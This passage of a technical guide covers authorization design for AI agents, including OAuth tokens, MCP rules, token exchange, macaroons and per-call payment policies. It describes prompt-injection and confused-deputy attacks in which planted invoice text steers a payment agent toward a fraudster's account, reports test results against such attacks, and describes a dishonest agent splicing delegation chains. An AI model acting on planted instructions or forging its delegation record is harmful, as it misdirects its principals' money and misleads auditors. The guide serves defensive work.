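The client_id field identifies the calling program, and sub, the subject, identifies the person whose authority it uses. The audience, aud, is the service that should accept the token. The scope field lists the permitted actions in terms the service defines. As in a WIT, cnf ties the token to the payer's key and exp gives the expiry time, here two minutes after the issue time, iat. The jti field is the token's unique ID.

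If the payer worked for the company and not for the clerk, sub would contain the payer's own identifier. Bertocci warns in *RFC 9068*, the standard for this token format, that this is risky if programs can choose their own client identifiers. A malicious program can choose the identifier of a powerful user, and a service that checks only sub may give it that user's rights.

Bertocci requires the payment system to make these checks:

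1. The token's header marks it as an access token, so that nobody can use another kind of signed token in its place.
2. The issuer is exactly the authorization server that the payment system expects.
3. The audience includes the payment system.
4. The signature is valid under one of the issuer's published keys.
5. The token hasn't expired.

Because clocks differ, the standard allows some leeway on expiry, usually up to a few minutes. That is harmless for a token that lasts an hour, but three minutes of leeway lets a two-minute token work for five minutes. A service for short-lived agents should therefore allow only a few seconds.

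The standard leaves it to the service to compare the request with the scope. Podala Narasimha recommends permitting only what both the user and the agent may do. If the clerk may approve payments up to €5,000 and the payer may schedule payments up to €500, the limit is €500. If the clerk has no authority over a certain supplier, the payer can't pay that supplier for her.

### MCP's rules

*Authorization* (2026), part of the July specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), applies OAuth to agent tools. Authorization is optional in MCP, and the rules cover only tool servers that agents reach over the web. A tool server that runs on the agent's machine and exchanges text with it directly should instead take its credentials from its environment, such as the settings the harness passes when it starts the server. The protocol therefore provides none of the following checks for these local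 tools.

The most important rule for web servers is to reject any token issued for a different audience, meaning a different server. The agent's software must specify the server when it requests a token. The server also must not pass the agent's token on, so the company's payment tool needs its own token to call the bank. Without these rules, a malicious tool server could take the token it received from a payer and use it at the payment system.

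The specification has clients send their tokens as bearer tokens. A company that wants key-bound tokens for payments has to add them itself.

If a reader requests a payment with a token that permits only reading, the payment server should answer like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="payments:schedule",
  resource_metadata="https://payments.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
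```

The harness can then ask the authorization server for a new token with the missing scope, which MCP calls step-up authorization. This is convenient when the agent hasn't been manipulated, but if planted text caused the request, the harness asks for the permission the attacker wants. The authorization server should therefore never grant a reader the payment scope, even if someone approves the request. MCP lets an agent that works on its own behalf give up instead of asking for the missing scope, which suits readers better.

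Another July change, described in Model Context Protocol (2026), puts the name of the requested tool in a header of the web request, so a gateway can refuse every call to a payment tool without reading the request's body. To enforce a €500 limit, the gateway still has to read the body, which contains the amount. It should also check that the tool named in the body matches the header, unless the server does.

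### Permissions with an amount and a supplier

A scope such as payments:schedule is too broad for a payer that should pay only one supplier. The company could define a scope for every supplier and every limit, but it would soon have thousands. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, define a structured permission that can replace the scope in the token:

```json
"authorization_details": [{
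  "type": "https://example.com/supplier-payment",
  "actions": ["schedule"],
  "locations": ["https://payments.example.com"],
  "supplier": "S-117",
  "max_amount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "500.00" }
}]
```

The fields type, actions and locations come from the standard. The company has to define supplier and max_amount itself, since the standard's payment example contains an exact amount rather than a maximum. The authorization server must refuse a permission that contains unknown fields, so misspelling max_amount causes an error rather than allowing an unlimited payment.

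Builders can easily grant too much access by listing several actions and data types in one permission, because the agent may then perform every listed action on every listed type. Suppose a payment agent should read invoices and schedule payments. A single permission that lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "invoices" and "payments" would also let it change invoices. Lodderstedt and colleagues avoid this by using a separate permission for each pair of action and data type.

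The standard has no general way to tell whether one structured permission is narrower than another, because each service defines its own fields, so the authorization server needs code for every type. MCP's authorization rules also don't list the standard, so a company that uses it with MCP tools has to make both ends support it. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), a February draft, would at least let a service return the exact permission that a request lacks, in a form the agent's software can use in its next request.

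### Roles, attributes and the request itself

The payment system can base its decision on three kinds of information. Role-based access control uses only the caller's role, so every invoice-payer has the same rights. Attribute-based access control also uses facts about the caller, the resource and the circumstances, for instance that this payer works on supplier S-117 and that the run is still open. A per-call policy uses all of these plus the values in the request.

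Roles alone are too coarse for actions whose danger depends on a value. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a Kubernetes role that lets an agent change how many copies of a program are running. The role can't also forbid the agent from setting the number to zero, which would shut the program down. Similarly, a role that allows a €50 payment also allows one of €50,000.

A per-call policy for the payers could be this short:

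```python
def allow_payment(token, request, accounts):
    invoice = accounts.find_invoice(request.invoice_id)
    return (
        token.role == "invoice-payer"
        and invoice.status == "open"
        and invoice.supplier == token.supplier
        and request.amount == invoice.amount_due
        and request.amount <= token.max_amount
        and request.account == accounts.bank_account(invoice.supplier)
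    )
```

The first check uses the role, and the next two use attributes of the invoice and the caller. The last three use values in the request. The final check stops the fraudster's payment because the account in the request isn't the one on file for the supplier.

The company could narrow the tool further by having the model supply only an invoice number, instead of a supplier number and an amount. The payment system would then look up the supplier and amount, and the policy would need fewer lines. This works only for tasks with a fixed pattern, such as paying invoices.

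Roles remain useful as an outer boundary. Few people can say from memory what 30 detailed rules permit in combination, but an auditor can easily check that the reader role never includes permission to make payments.

### From a task to a list of permissions

The clerk types a request such as "check S-117's open invoices for duplicates and pay what is due" rather than writing a policy. A person or a system then has to turn that request into permissions, and the draft by Kasselman and colleagues does not cover this step.

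A literal translation of the task would let the agent read the supplier's open invoices and pay them. That is too narrow, because a duplicate is often a copy of an invoice the company has already paid. The agent couldn't see the paid invoice, so it would pay again. A cautious builder might instead let the agent read all invoices and pay any supplier up to €500. That covers the task, but a planted instruction could then cause the agent to pay a supplier unrelated to the task.

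Builders commonly give an agent too few permissions or too many, but they notice only the first error, because a missing permission stops the agent at once and somebody complains. An excessive permission has no visible effect until an attacker uses it, so permissions tend to grow. MCP's rules add to this when a server doesn't indicate which scopes a request needs, because the agent's software should then ask for every scope on the server's published list. Under MCP, that list is supposed to contain only the minimum scopes needed for basic use, but nothing guarantees that the server's operator has kept it short.

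For the invoice run, an administrator can write the translation once, as a template with a blank for the supplier. The harness fills in the blank from the accounts. Templates aren't practical for a general assistant, because nobody can write them for every combination of available tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

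A model can translate such tasks into permissions, but it should do so before it reads any invoice, web page or other outside text, because planted text could otherwise add a permission. Ordinary code should then remove any permission that the user's or the agent's role doesn't allow. A mistaken translation can still waste the clerk's time or give the agent more permissions than the task needs, but it can't give the agent permissions outside those roles.

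The company also has to choose between fixing permissions at the start and granting them as needed. Fixed permissions are safer against planted text because they don't depend on anything the agent reads later. However, they have to cover every step the agent might take, so they are often too broad for any one step. Granting permissions as needed keeps the agent's access small at first but requires a decision by a person or a rule during the task.

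A further drawback of MCP's version is that a token accumulates permissions over a long task. When an agent's software asks for a new scope, it should also request all its earlier scopes again, so that the agent doesn't lose access it still needs. An orchestrator that works all day could end up with every permission that any of its steps required. A payer that exists for two minutes has little time to accumulate permissions, so it makes sense to start a new agent for a step that needs different ones.

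Software also has to support later requests for more permissions. In a February post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user reported having to log out and repeat the whole approval to add one scope. Cursor may have fixed this since. Where adding a permission is that awkward, people will probably approve everything at the start.

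For the invoice run, fixed permissions are clearly better. The orchestrator can wait for a reader to finish, and its harness can then start a payer with a token for one supplier.

### A genuine agent with a hostile request

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. For example, a fraudster with no account or credentials at a company can trick its payment agent by writing an invoice that the agent reads. The agent's identity and permission are valid, but the purpose of its request is hostile, and its token doesn't describe that purpose.

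Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorization as well as a weakness of the model. They say an authorization decision should use two records. One shows who passed authority to whom, here from the clerk to the orchestrator to the payer, and the other shows where information came from. The payment is acceptable under the first record but not the second, because the account number came from an outsider's invoice, and an outsider has no right to choose where the company's money goes.

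The second record is hard to keep. Once the model has read the invoice, any word in it might have influenced any later output, and the harness can't look inside the model to check. But it can check where the values in a request came from. An amount may come from the invoice if it matches the amount a person approved, but an account number may come only from the supplier's file. The last line of the policy above enforces the rule for account numbers without tracing anything, because it accepts only the account on file.

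Narrower permissions limit the harm a confused deputy can do, but they can't stop a fraudster from using the agent's authority. If the payer may pay only S-117, at its known account, a planted instruction can at worst send money to a real supplier rather than a stranger, and the company may still have to get it back.

### What aiAuthZ blocked

aiAuthZ, the gateway that Kodathala built, addresses one form of this problem. It runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. The user's software signs every message to the agent with a secret key, and each tool call has to include the number of the user's latest verified message. The gateway applies that user's role, whatever names appear in the text. It then checks the request's values and limits how often agents may call each tool.

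In the tests with 15 models and eight attacks, the gateway blocked every dangerous call that the models attempted. The rules were bound to refuse these calls, because in each scenario the caller had no right to use the dangerous tool. Kodathala admits this but argues that the result is useful because it shows the outcome no longer depends on the model. The gateway added at most 0.03 milliseconds to a call, while the model took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. A safety classifier, a model that detects harmful text, flagged only four of the eight attacks, since the rest looked like ordinary requests.

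A second test is more informative because it removes parts of the design. It used nine cases from the same earlier study:

| Design | Cases blocked |
|---|---|
| aiAuthZ, with verified users and checks on the request's values | 9 of 9 |
| Checks on the request's values only, in the style of a system called Open Agent Passport | 4 of 9 |
| Tokens for delegated authority only, in the style of AIP | 0 of 9 |

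In the five cases that separate the first two designs, an outsider pretended to be the owner and asked for something the owner may do. A rule that looks only at the request must either allow it from both the owner and the outsider or refuse it from both. AIP's score of zero is unfair, as Kodathala also points out, because its tokens are meant to work alongside a policy. Kodathala wrote the simplified versions of both rivals and chose the cases, so the table is evidence about which components matter and not a ranking of products.

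The third test is closest to the invoice run. AgentDojo is a public set of tasks and attacks for agents, and its banking tasks include payments. The attacker plants text that asks for money or a password change. Kodathala added a list of known payees to the gateway and compared it with spotlighting, a method that marks outside text so that the model can recognise it:

| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
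|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Spotlighting | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spotlighting | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 40% |

The gateway blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, but no attack succeeded without a defence either, so the blocked calls don't show that it prevented any thefts. On these tasks, the gateway made the agents less useful without measurably improving their security. It refused one legitimate first payment to a new payee, which lowered the completion rate from 100% to 80% and implies that the rate was based on only about five tasks. With 20 attacks per condition, the two successes under spotlighting could also be due to chance.

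Verified identity did not help here, because the agent had the same rights whether it followed the user or the planted text. The list of payees alone blocked the calls, and Kodathala writes that any fixed policy with the same list would have blocked them too. The invoice company is in the same situation, so it should adopt the list before the signed messages, which suit a chat with several people better than an unattended run.

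aiAuthZ is one person's preprint, and all these figures come from its inventor. They support a modest conclusion. Simple rules outside the model reliably stop the calls they cover, at almost no cost in time, and the real cost is in legitimate work that the rules didn't anticipate.

### Harm from many permitted calls

A policy that checks one call at a time can't stop harm that builds up over many calls. Suppose a dishonest supplier submits 20 invoices of €480 for work it never did. Each invoice is open, each amount is below €500, and the account on file is correct. At one call every six seconds, a payer can schedule all 20 payments within its two minutes, and the company loses €9,600.

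Kodathala acknowledges that aiAuthZ doesn't prevent such sequences. Its rate limits help a little, but they cap the number of calls, not the amount spent. A limit of 20 calls an hour allows 20 payments, whether each is for €10 or €500.

A budget is the obvious remedy, but it is harder to enforce when agents are short-lived. If each paying agent has a budget of €1,000, the supplier can collect more by waiting for the next agent. The company therefore has to keep totals for whatever outlasts the agent, such as the supplier, the clerk and the whole run. A daily limit of €1,000 per supplier would have stopped the scheme after two payments, whichever agents made them.

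Agents that run at the same time can also overspend a shared budget. Suppose €600 remains in the run's budget and two agents each have a €480 payment to make. Each checks the budget, finds €600, and schedules its payment, so together they spend €960. To prevent this, the payment system has to check the budget and deduct the payment in one step, so that the second agent finds only €120.

Budgets work for money because it is easy to add up, but it is much harder to say how much information is too much. Each reader may access one supplier's prices, which is fairly harmless, but a file with the prices and bank accounts of all 40 suppliers would be valuable to a competitor or a fraudster. The orchestrator receives all the readers' results, so it could assemble such a file using only permitted calls. If it may also send email, it can leak the file with one more, and the invoice system and the mail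 system each handle only their own part of this sequence.

Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined effects and enforcement while an agent runs as the two main gaps in current designs. A partial answer to the first is to prevent dangerous combinations. Podala Narasimha describes a rule that Meta published, based on an observation by the programmer Simon Willison. Serious harm usually requires an agent to read untrusted text, have access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and be able to communicate with the outside or change something. An agent that lacks one of these abilities can do much less damage. The readers have to read invoices, which are sensitive, so the company needs the IP rules that stop readers from connecting to outside servers.

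But a reader still sends its results to the orchestrator, and those results may contain the planted text. The harness should accept only invoice numbers and a yes or no for each duplicate, and discard any other text. The drawback is that a reader can no longer explain an unusual case in free text.

### Asking a person

Human approval can catch some of what the rules miss, but it is slow. If each of the 40 sub-agents makes ten tool calls, and the clerk needs ten seconds to judge each one, she spends about 67 minutes on a run that should take a few minutes. She is more likely to start clicking "approve" without reading. Kodathala's experiments had no human approvers, so they don't show how soon that happens, but someone who has to approve 400 calls a day is unlikely to keep checking each one carefully.

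An approval also has to reach the component that enforces the limit. MCP lets a tool server pause a call and ask the user to confirm it, and the agent's software then sends the call again with the answer. Kasselman and colleagues argue that a click isn't an authorization by itself, because the service can't verify that the answer came from a person rather than from the agent's software. They want the authorization server to ask the user directly, for example through a phone app, and then issue a token for the approved action. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for this isn't well suited to approvals in the middle of a task.

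The text the clerk sees matters as much as the route. If the model writes the summary, planted text can influence it, and she may approve "Pay S-117 €480" without learning that the account is new. The payment system should write the message from the values in the actual request.

The company could therefore ask the clerk only about unusual payments, such as the first to a new payee, one to an account that differs from the one on file, or one that takes a supplier's total above its daily limit. Under this rule, the legitimate payment that aiAuthZ refused would have gone through after a ten-second check. The clerk would also see the fraudster's €480 payment, with the old and new account numbers side by side.

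## Passing narrower permissions to sub-agents

In the invoice run, a payer's token for one supplier comes from the orchestrator's much broader authority, because the clerk approves the run once and never deals with the sub-agents directly. Delegation means one principal lets another act with part of its authority. Attenuation is the rule that this authority can shrink at each step but never grow.

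### The intersection rule

A permission can be treated as the set of requests that it allows, such as every payment to supplier S-117 of up to €500. The rule for a sub-agent is then:

```
sub-agent's permissions ⊆
    parent's permissions ∩ user's permissions ∩ what the sub-task needs
```

The intersection (∩) contains only the requests that appear in every set, and ⊆ means the sub-agent may get less than that but never more. For a limit on an amount, the intersection is the lowest limit. If the agents work for the company and not for a user, the formula omits the user's set.

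| | Reader for S-104 | Payer for S-117 |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator holds | Read all invoices, schedule payments up to €10,000 | Read all invoices, schedule payments up to €10,000 |
| The clerk may | Read all invoices, approve payments up to €5,000 | Read all invoices, approve payments up to €5,000 |
| The sub-task needs | Read S-104's invoices | Read S-117's invoices, pay S-117 up to €500 |
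| The sub-agent gets at most | Read S-104's invoices | Read S-117's invoices, pay S-117 up to €500 |

In both columns, the needs of the sub-task determine the result. The other two sets matter when the orchestrator asks for too much. Suppose planted text leads its model to request a payer for S-117 with a limit of €8,000. The clerk's own limit cuts this to €5,000, which is still ten times what a payer should have. The third set offers no protection against a misled model, because the model chose it. The company can add a fourth set, the fixed permissions of the payer role, which brings the limit back down to €500.

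The rule holds over any number of steps. If a payer starts a sub-agent of its own, that agent can do only what the payer, the orchestrator and the clerk can all do.

Mechanisms exist for narrowing the permissions an agent passes to its sub-agents, but most leave the narrowing to whoever configures them. South warned in October 2025 that agents that start other agents create complex chains of authorization without clear mechanisms for narrowing permissions.

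### Token exchange, step by step

Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, defines the standard way to trade one token for another. For a payer, the exchange could go like this:

1. The clerk approves the run, and the orchestrator's harness receives a token that identifies her as the user and the orchestrator as the program acting for her.
2. The harness starts a payer. The payer's own harness gets an identity token, keeps the private key, and sends the identity token to the orchestrator's harness.
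3. The orchestrator's harness authenticates to the authorization server and sends both tokens, together with the service and the scope that the payer needs.
4. The server checks who is asking, validates both tokens, and works out the intersection.
5. The server returns a new token, and the orchestrator's harness hands it to the payer's harness. The orchestrator's broader token never leaves its own harness.

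The request in step 3, without its web encoding, looks like this:

```
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token=<the orchestrator's token, issued for the clerk>
subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token=<the payer's identity token>
actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
resource=https://payments.example.com
scope=payments:schedule
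```

The subject token represents the party whose authority is at stake, and the actor token represents the party that will use it. The new token could contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "sub": "clerk-204",
  "scope": "payments:schedule",
  "exp": 1796115840,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-payer",
    "act": {
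      "sub": "spiffe://example.com/finance/orchestrator"
    }
  }
}
```

The act field records who acts for whom. The outermost entry is the current actor, here the payer, and nested entries are earlier actors. The entries show that the orchestrator acted for the clerk and then passed part of the work to the payer. The supplier and the €500 limit would go into a structured permission next to the scope.

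The standard (Jones) defines the token request and response but doesn't require the server to make the new token narrower than the old one. It leaves that policy to the operator. If the operator forgets the intersection in step 4, the token exchange still works but does not narrow permissions.

If the server doesn't authenticate the program requesting a token exchange, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. A request that lists several scopes and several services also covers every scope at every service. An orchestrator that requests read and pay scopes for both the invoice system and the payment system is requesting four permissions when it probably needs two, so it should make a separate request for each service.

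### Delegation and impersonation

If the orchestrator's harness sends a subject token without an actor token, the result is what Jones calls impersonation rather than delegation. The new token contains the clerk's identifier but no act field, so the payment system can't distinguish the agent from the clerk. The agent has the clerk's rights, within the limits the token sets.

With impersonation, the payment system would apply the clerk's €5,000 limit to a payer, and its log would record her as having scheduled the payments. This is why South wants delegation to replace impersonation.

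Impersonation persists because it works with existing services, most of which look up a user and don't recognize an act field. If the payment system reads only sub, a delegation token gives the payer the same rights as an impersonation token would, even though it includes act. A builder should test this by sending a €600 payment with a payer's token and checking that the payment system refuses it.

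### Red Hat's build

A working example is in Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026), a June post about a demo on OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes. A user called Alice wants an agent named summarizer-tech to summarise a document:

1. Alice signs in through Keycloak, an open-source authorization server, and receives a token.
2. She picks summarizer-tech from a menu, and her request goes to the agent service, a gateway for all the agents.
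3. Envoy, a proxy that runs beside the agent service, intercepts the request before it arrives.
4. The proxy sends Alice's token to Keycloak and exchanges it for one that contains both Alice and summarizer-tech.
5. The agent service receives the new token and forwards it to the document service.
6. The document service checks Keycloak's signature, reads the two names, and asks a policy engine whether this user and this agent may both have the document.

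The policy engine allows access only to documents that both the user and the agent are permitted to see. In the demo's policy, summarizer-tech can see finance and engineering documents, summarizer-hr can see only HR documents, and Alice belongs to engineering and finance. If she picks summarizer-hr by mistake, she gets nothing because the two sets of permissions don't overlap. Deploying an agent under the name summarizer-everything gives it no access until an administrator writes a rule for it.

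The proxy performs the exchange, so the agent's code contains no authentication logic. This suits short-lived agents, because developers would otherwise have to implement the exchange correctly in every new agent.

SPIFFE certificates protect the connections between the services and identify the agent service. The individual agent's name appears only in the token. Red Hat writes that a compromised service can't forge the token and that a stolen token can't get past the certificate check. This is true if the attacker has only a certificate or only a token, but a compromised agent service has a valid certificate and the tokens of every user working through it at the time.

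Builders shouldn't copy the demo's token format because it puts the agent in `sub` and Alice in `act`, the reverse of the standard the post cites. A service that follows the standard would read the token as Alice acting for summarizer-tech, and a payment system that looks up the user's limit under `sub` would find the agent instead of Alice.

The demo also covers only one agent. The company's invoice run would need a second exchange between the orchestrator and each payer. Red Hat also says it had not yet solved the "last mile", turning the token into a credential that an outside service such as GitHub or Slack accepts.

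### Tokens that the holder can narrow

Token exchange requires a call to a server for every sub-agent. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose permissions the holder can narrow without contacting a server. It relies on a keyed hash, a short value computed from a message and a secret key. Nobody can compute the correct value for a message without the key, or work out the key from the value.

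Suppose the payment system creates a macaroon for the orchestrator. It picks an identifier, run-0417, and notes that this identifier allows payments of up to €10,000. It then hashes the identifier with a secret key K that it never shares:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "run-0417")
```

The macaroon consists of the identifier and s0. To start a payer, the orchestrator's harness adds two restrictions, which Birgisson and colleagues call caveats. For each one, it uses the previous result as the key:

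```
s1 = HMAC(s0, "supplier = S-117")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 500")
```

The payer receives the identifier, the text of both restrictions and s2. It doesn't receive s0 or s1. When it requests a payment of €480 to S-117, the payment system does this:

1. It starts from K and the identifier and computes s0.
2. It applies the two restrictions in order and computes s1 and s2.
3. It compares its s2 with the one in the macaroon. If they match, nobody has changed the text.
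4. It checks that the request satisfies every restriction. A payment of €480 to S-203 would fail here.

An attacker who has taken over the payer would like to get rid of the €500 limit. Deleting the text doesn't work, because the payment system would then stop at s1, which doesn't match the s2 in the macaroon. To make the shortened version valid, the attacker needs s1, and s1 was the key that produced s2, so it can't be recovered. Changing 500 to 5000 fails for the same reason. The attacker can still add things. The value s2 works as a key for a third restriction, so anyone with the payer's macaroon can compute

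```
s3 = HMAC(s2, "amount <= 5000")
```

but this gains nothing, because the payment system enforces all the restrictions and the lower limit still applies.

The method depends on the harness keeping s0 away from the payer. If the orchestrator's own macaroon ends up in a log that the payer can read, the attacker can use that one instead. A macaroon is also a bearer token by default, so anyone who holds it can use it. The orchestrator's harness can fix this without asking anyone, by adding a restriction that requires each request to be signed with a particular private key.

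A restriction can also require fresh evidence from another service. For example, the payment system could accept the macaroon only if it comes with a statement that the run is still open, issued by the accounts department's server within the last minute.

*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) studies the construction formally and, according to Birgisson and colleagues, includes complete security proofs. The main weakness is practical, because checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone who has K can create a macaroon with no restrictions. The payment system therefore can't let the company's gateway or an outside bank do the checking.

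Public-key variants remove this weakness. The issuer signs a statement that the holder of key A may pay up to €10,000. When the orchestrator's harness starts a payer, it generates a new key pair, B, and uses A to sign a second statement that the holder of B may pay S-117 up to €500. The payer gets both statements and B's private key. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the chain, and the payer can't use the first statement alone because it doesn't have A's private key. Biscuit, an open-source token format, follows this pattern.

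In 2014 the extra computing was a serious objection. Birgisson and colleagues timed a server of that period at 2.8 microseconds for a keyed hash, 458 for an RSA signature and 54,000 for generating an RSA key pair. Modern elliptic-curve keys take a tiny fraction of that time to generate, so the objection is now much weaker.

A bigger obstacle is that macaroons have no standard, so two companies that want to exchange them have to agree on the wording of every restriction. Madden (2024) shows that ordinary OAuth fields such as scope, audience and expiry time can serve as macaroon restrictions. But Madden also gives two reasons not to use macaroons, which are the missing standard and the unpopularity of the library that most implementations follow.

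### Transaction tokens

A payment system is often several programs. One receives the request, another looks up the invoice, and a third sends the order to the bank. An attacker who controls the second program could change the amount before it reaches the third.

*Transaction Tokens*, an IETF draft by Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), addresses this. When the €480 request arrives, the receiving program uses token exchange to trade the payer's access token for a transaction token. The new token contains a unique transaction number, the clerk's identifier, the purpose, and details such as the supplier and the amount. Every program that handles the payment must pass the token on unmodified, and the last one can compare the amount in its instructions with the amount in the token.

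Every program in a chain receives the same transaction token, so the token does not narrow authority and is a poor fit for passing permissions from an orchestrator to its sub-agents. If the orchestrator passed its own transaction token to all 40 sub-agents, those that read data would have the same token as those that make payments. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes replacing the token each time one agent hands over to another, while keeping the original user and actor fixed. This is an individual proposal. The main transaction token draft already has consensus in an IETF working group, which plans to submit it for approval in December 2026.

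Transaction tokens last minutes at most, but a thief can use a stolen one until it expires. A program can refuse a transaction number it has seen before, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always feasible when several instances of the program run side by side without shared memory.

### Passing authority to another organisation

The bank doesn't accept tokens from the company's authorization server, and a transaction token isn't valid outside the company either. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, combine token exchange with an older OAuth method to cross this boundary:

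1. The payer's harness looks up the address of the bank's authorization server.
2. It sends its token to the company's own authorization server and asks for a grant that the bank will accept.
3. The company's server returns a signed grant addressed to the bank's server. In the draft's example, it lasts 60 seconds.
4. The harness presents the grant to the bank's server.
5. The bank's server checks the signature with the company's public key, works out which of its customers the grant refers to, and returns an access token of its own.
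6. The harness uses that token at the bank's payment service.

This works only if the bank and the company already trust each other's servers, but the bank doesn't need to know anything about individual payers.

Either server can rewrite the contents. The clerk may have a different identifier at the bank, and the company can leave out facts that the bank doesn't need, such as her department. The company's server has to check that the grant gives no more access than the token it received. The basic exchange standard doesn't state this limit as firmly. Both sides still have to agree on what their scopes mean. If "payments:schedule" covers only domestic transfers at the company but also foreign ones at the bank, the payer gains authority at the bank even though everyone has followed the rules.

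The draft advises the bank against issuing refresh tokens, which a program can use to get new access tokens later. A payer with a refresh token could keep getting access at the bank after the clerk's session at the company had ended.

This is the most mature of the newer methods. By August 2026, Schwenkschuster and colleagues' draft was in the queue for publication as a standard, and Okta and Auth0 had each built one side of the exchange. *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (2026), an individual draft, suggests connecting this method with transaction tokens, so that a program in the middle of a payment could exchange its transaction token for a grant at the boundary.

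### Server or holder?

The company can therefore have its authorization server issue every narrower token, or let the orchestrator's harness narrow tokens itself with macaroons or a public-key variant.

| | Server-issued tokens | Holder-narrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Central control | The server can refuse any delegation | Any holder can delegate, within its own limits |
| Speed | One network request per sub-agent | A short local computation |
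| Revocation | The server can refuse new tokens, but issued ones may work until they expire | Cancelling the original cancels everything derived from it |
| Visibility | The server sees every delegation | Only the holder sees it, until someone uses the token |

As the revocation row shows, macaroons can be easier to revoke than tokens issued by a central server. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting it after the server revokes it. The system that created a macaroon also checks it, so deleting that system's entry for run-0417 immediately disables the orchestrator's macaroon and all 40 derived from it. Cancelling just one payer is harder and requires a separate restriction for that payer. A public-key variant loses the revocation advantage when other services check the chain without asking the issuer.

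Speed is unlikely to matter for the invoice run, which needs only 40 exchanges. On a platform that starts 250 agents a second, the server would have to handle 250 exchanges a second on top of issuing identities. In a Python test by Birgisson and colleagues, adding a restriction took about 55 microseconds. Adding two restrictions for each of those 250 agents would take 27 milliseconds of computing per second, or about 3% of one processor core.

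Those timings are from 2014 and don't include network delay. Red Hat gives no timings for its build, and the OAuth drafts contain none. Kodathala's test measured whether simplified delegation tokens stop attacks, not how fast they are. Builders who worry about delay will have to measure token exchange in their own networks.

Server-issued tokens are the better choice for the invoice run. The company already needs an authorization server, which can easily handle 40 requests and records which payer received which permission. Holder-narrowed tokens make more sense when a very large number of agents start or when agents can't always reach the server.

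### Chains, shared agents and parents that end

Suppose a payer starts a third agent, rented from another firm, to check bank details. The token's act field now lists three actors, but Jones allows the payment system to base its decision only on the main fields and the current actor; earlier actors are "informational only". The authorization server, which handles each exchange as it happens, therefore has to enforce a rule such as "no payment may pass through a rented agent". The act field can also list more actors than there are agents, because an agent that exchanges its own token twice can appear twice.

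An act chain can also be wrong. The server signs the token as a whole, so an outsider can't edit the chain, but the steps aren't individually signed. A dishonest agent could combine tokens from two unrelated tasks and get a validly signed record of a delegation that never happened, according to *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an unreviewed and partly AI-assisted mailing-list note from February 2026. If nobody checks the chain against other records, an auditor could blame the wrong agent.

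A field called may_act makes this harder. The orchestrator's token can use it to name invoice-payer as the only agent that may act for the clerk, and the server can then refuse an exchange that presents any other actor. This doesn't help if the attacker controls a real invoice-payer. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to record a chain, some of which let a service verify it. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a short-lived, key-bound token that carries evidence of the chain into the next exchange. Both are individual drafts, so for now the company should compare chains with the harness's record of which agents it started.

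A sub-agent that serves two parents needs a separate token for each job, and the harness has to choose the token according to which parent sent the request. For example, a duplicate checker might work for the clerk's orchestrator on S-117 and for a colleague's orchestrator on S-203. If it holds both permissions at once, text planted in an S-117 invoice can make it read S-203's invoices. If it holds only the permissions both parents share, it may be unable to read anything. South notes that no popular protocol supports agents that several users share. An easy solution for short-lived agents is to start a separate checker for each parent.

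A parent may also end before its sub-agent. If the orchestrator crashes at 9:02, a payer whose token lasts until 9:04 can go on paying for two minutes with nothing to receive its results. Jones describes a token exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so ending the first doesn't normally end the second. A transaction token may even outlive the token it came from if the token service allows it. With macaroons, the sub-agent inherits the parent's expiry time and can't remove it, but its macaroon still works until then if the parent crashes early. The authorization server should at least never give a sub-agent a later expiry time than its parent's. The company should decide whether a payer stops at once or finishes the payment it has begun, as stopping halfway isn't always safer.

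### Narrow permissions that recombine

The intersection rule applies to each request separately. It ensures that sub-agents can make only requests that the orchestrator could have made, but it doesn't limit their combined total. Suppose the orchestrator has a budget of €10,000 for the whole run and starts 25 payers over the day, each with a budget of €500. Each payer satisfies the rule, yet together they can spend €12,500. Unless the payment system already keeps one total for the run, the harness should subtract each payer's budget from the orchestrator's before it starts the next one.

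Jobs that a company deliberately keeps separate need similar care. Many companies don't let the person who changes a supplier's bank account also approve payments to it. An orchestrator with both permissions could start one sub-agent to change the account and another to pay the invoice. Both tokens would be narrow and pass the intersection rule, yet a fraudster who had misled the orchestrator into putting their account on file would receive the money. To prevent this, the company has to withhold one of the two permissions from the orchestrator, because narrowing the sub-agents' tokens further wouldn't help.

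## Telling apart many copies of one model

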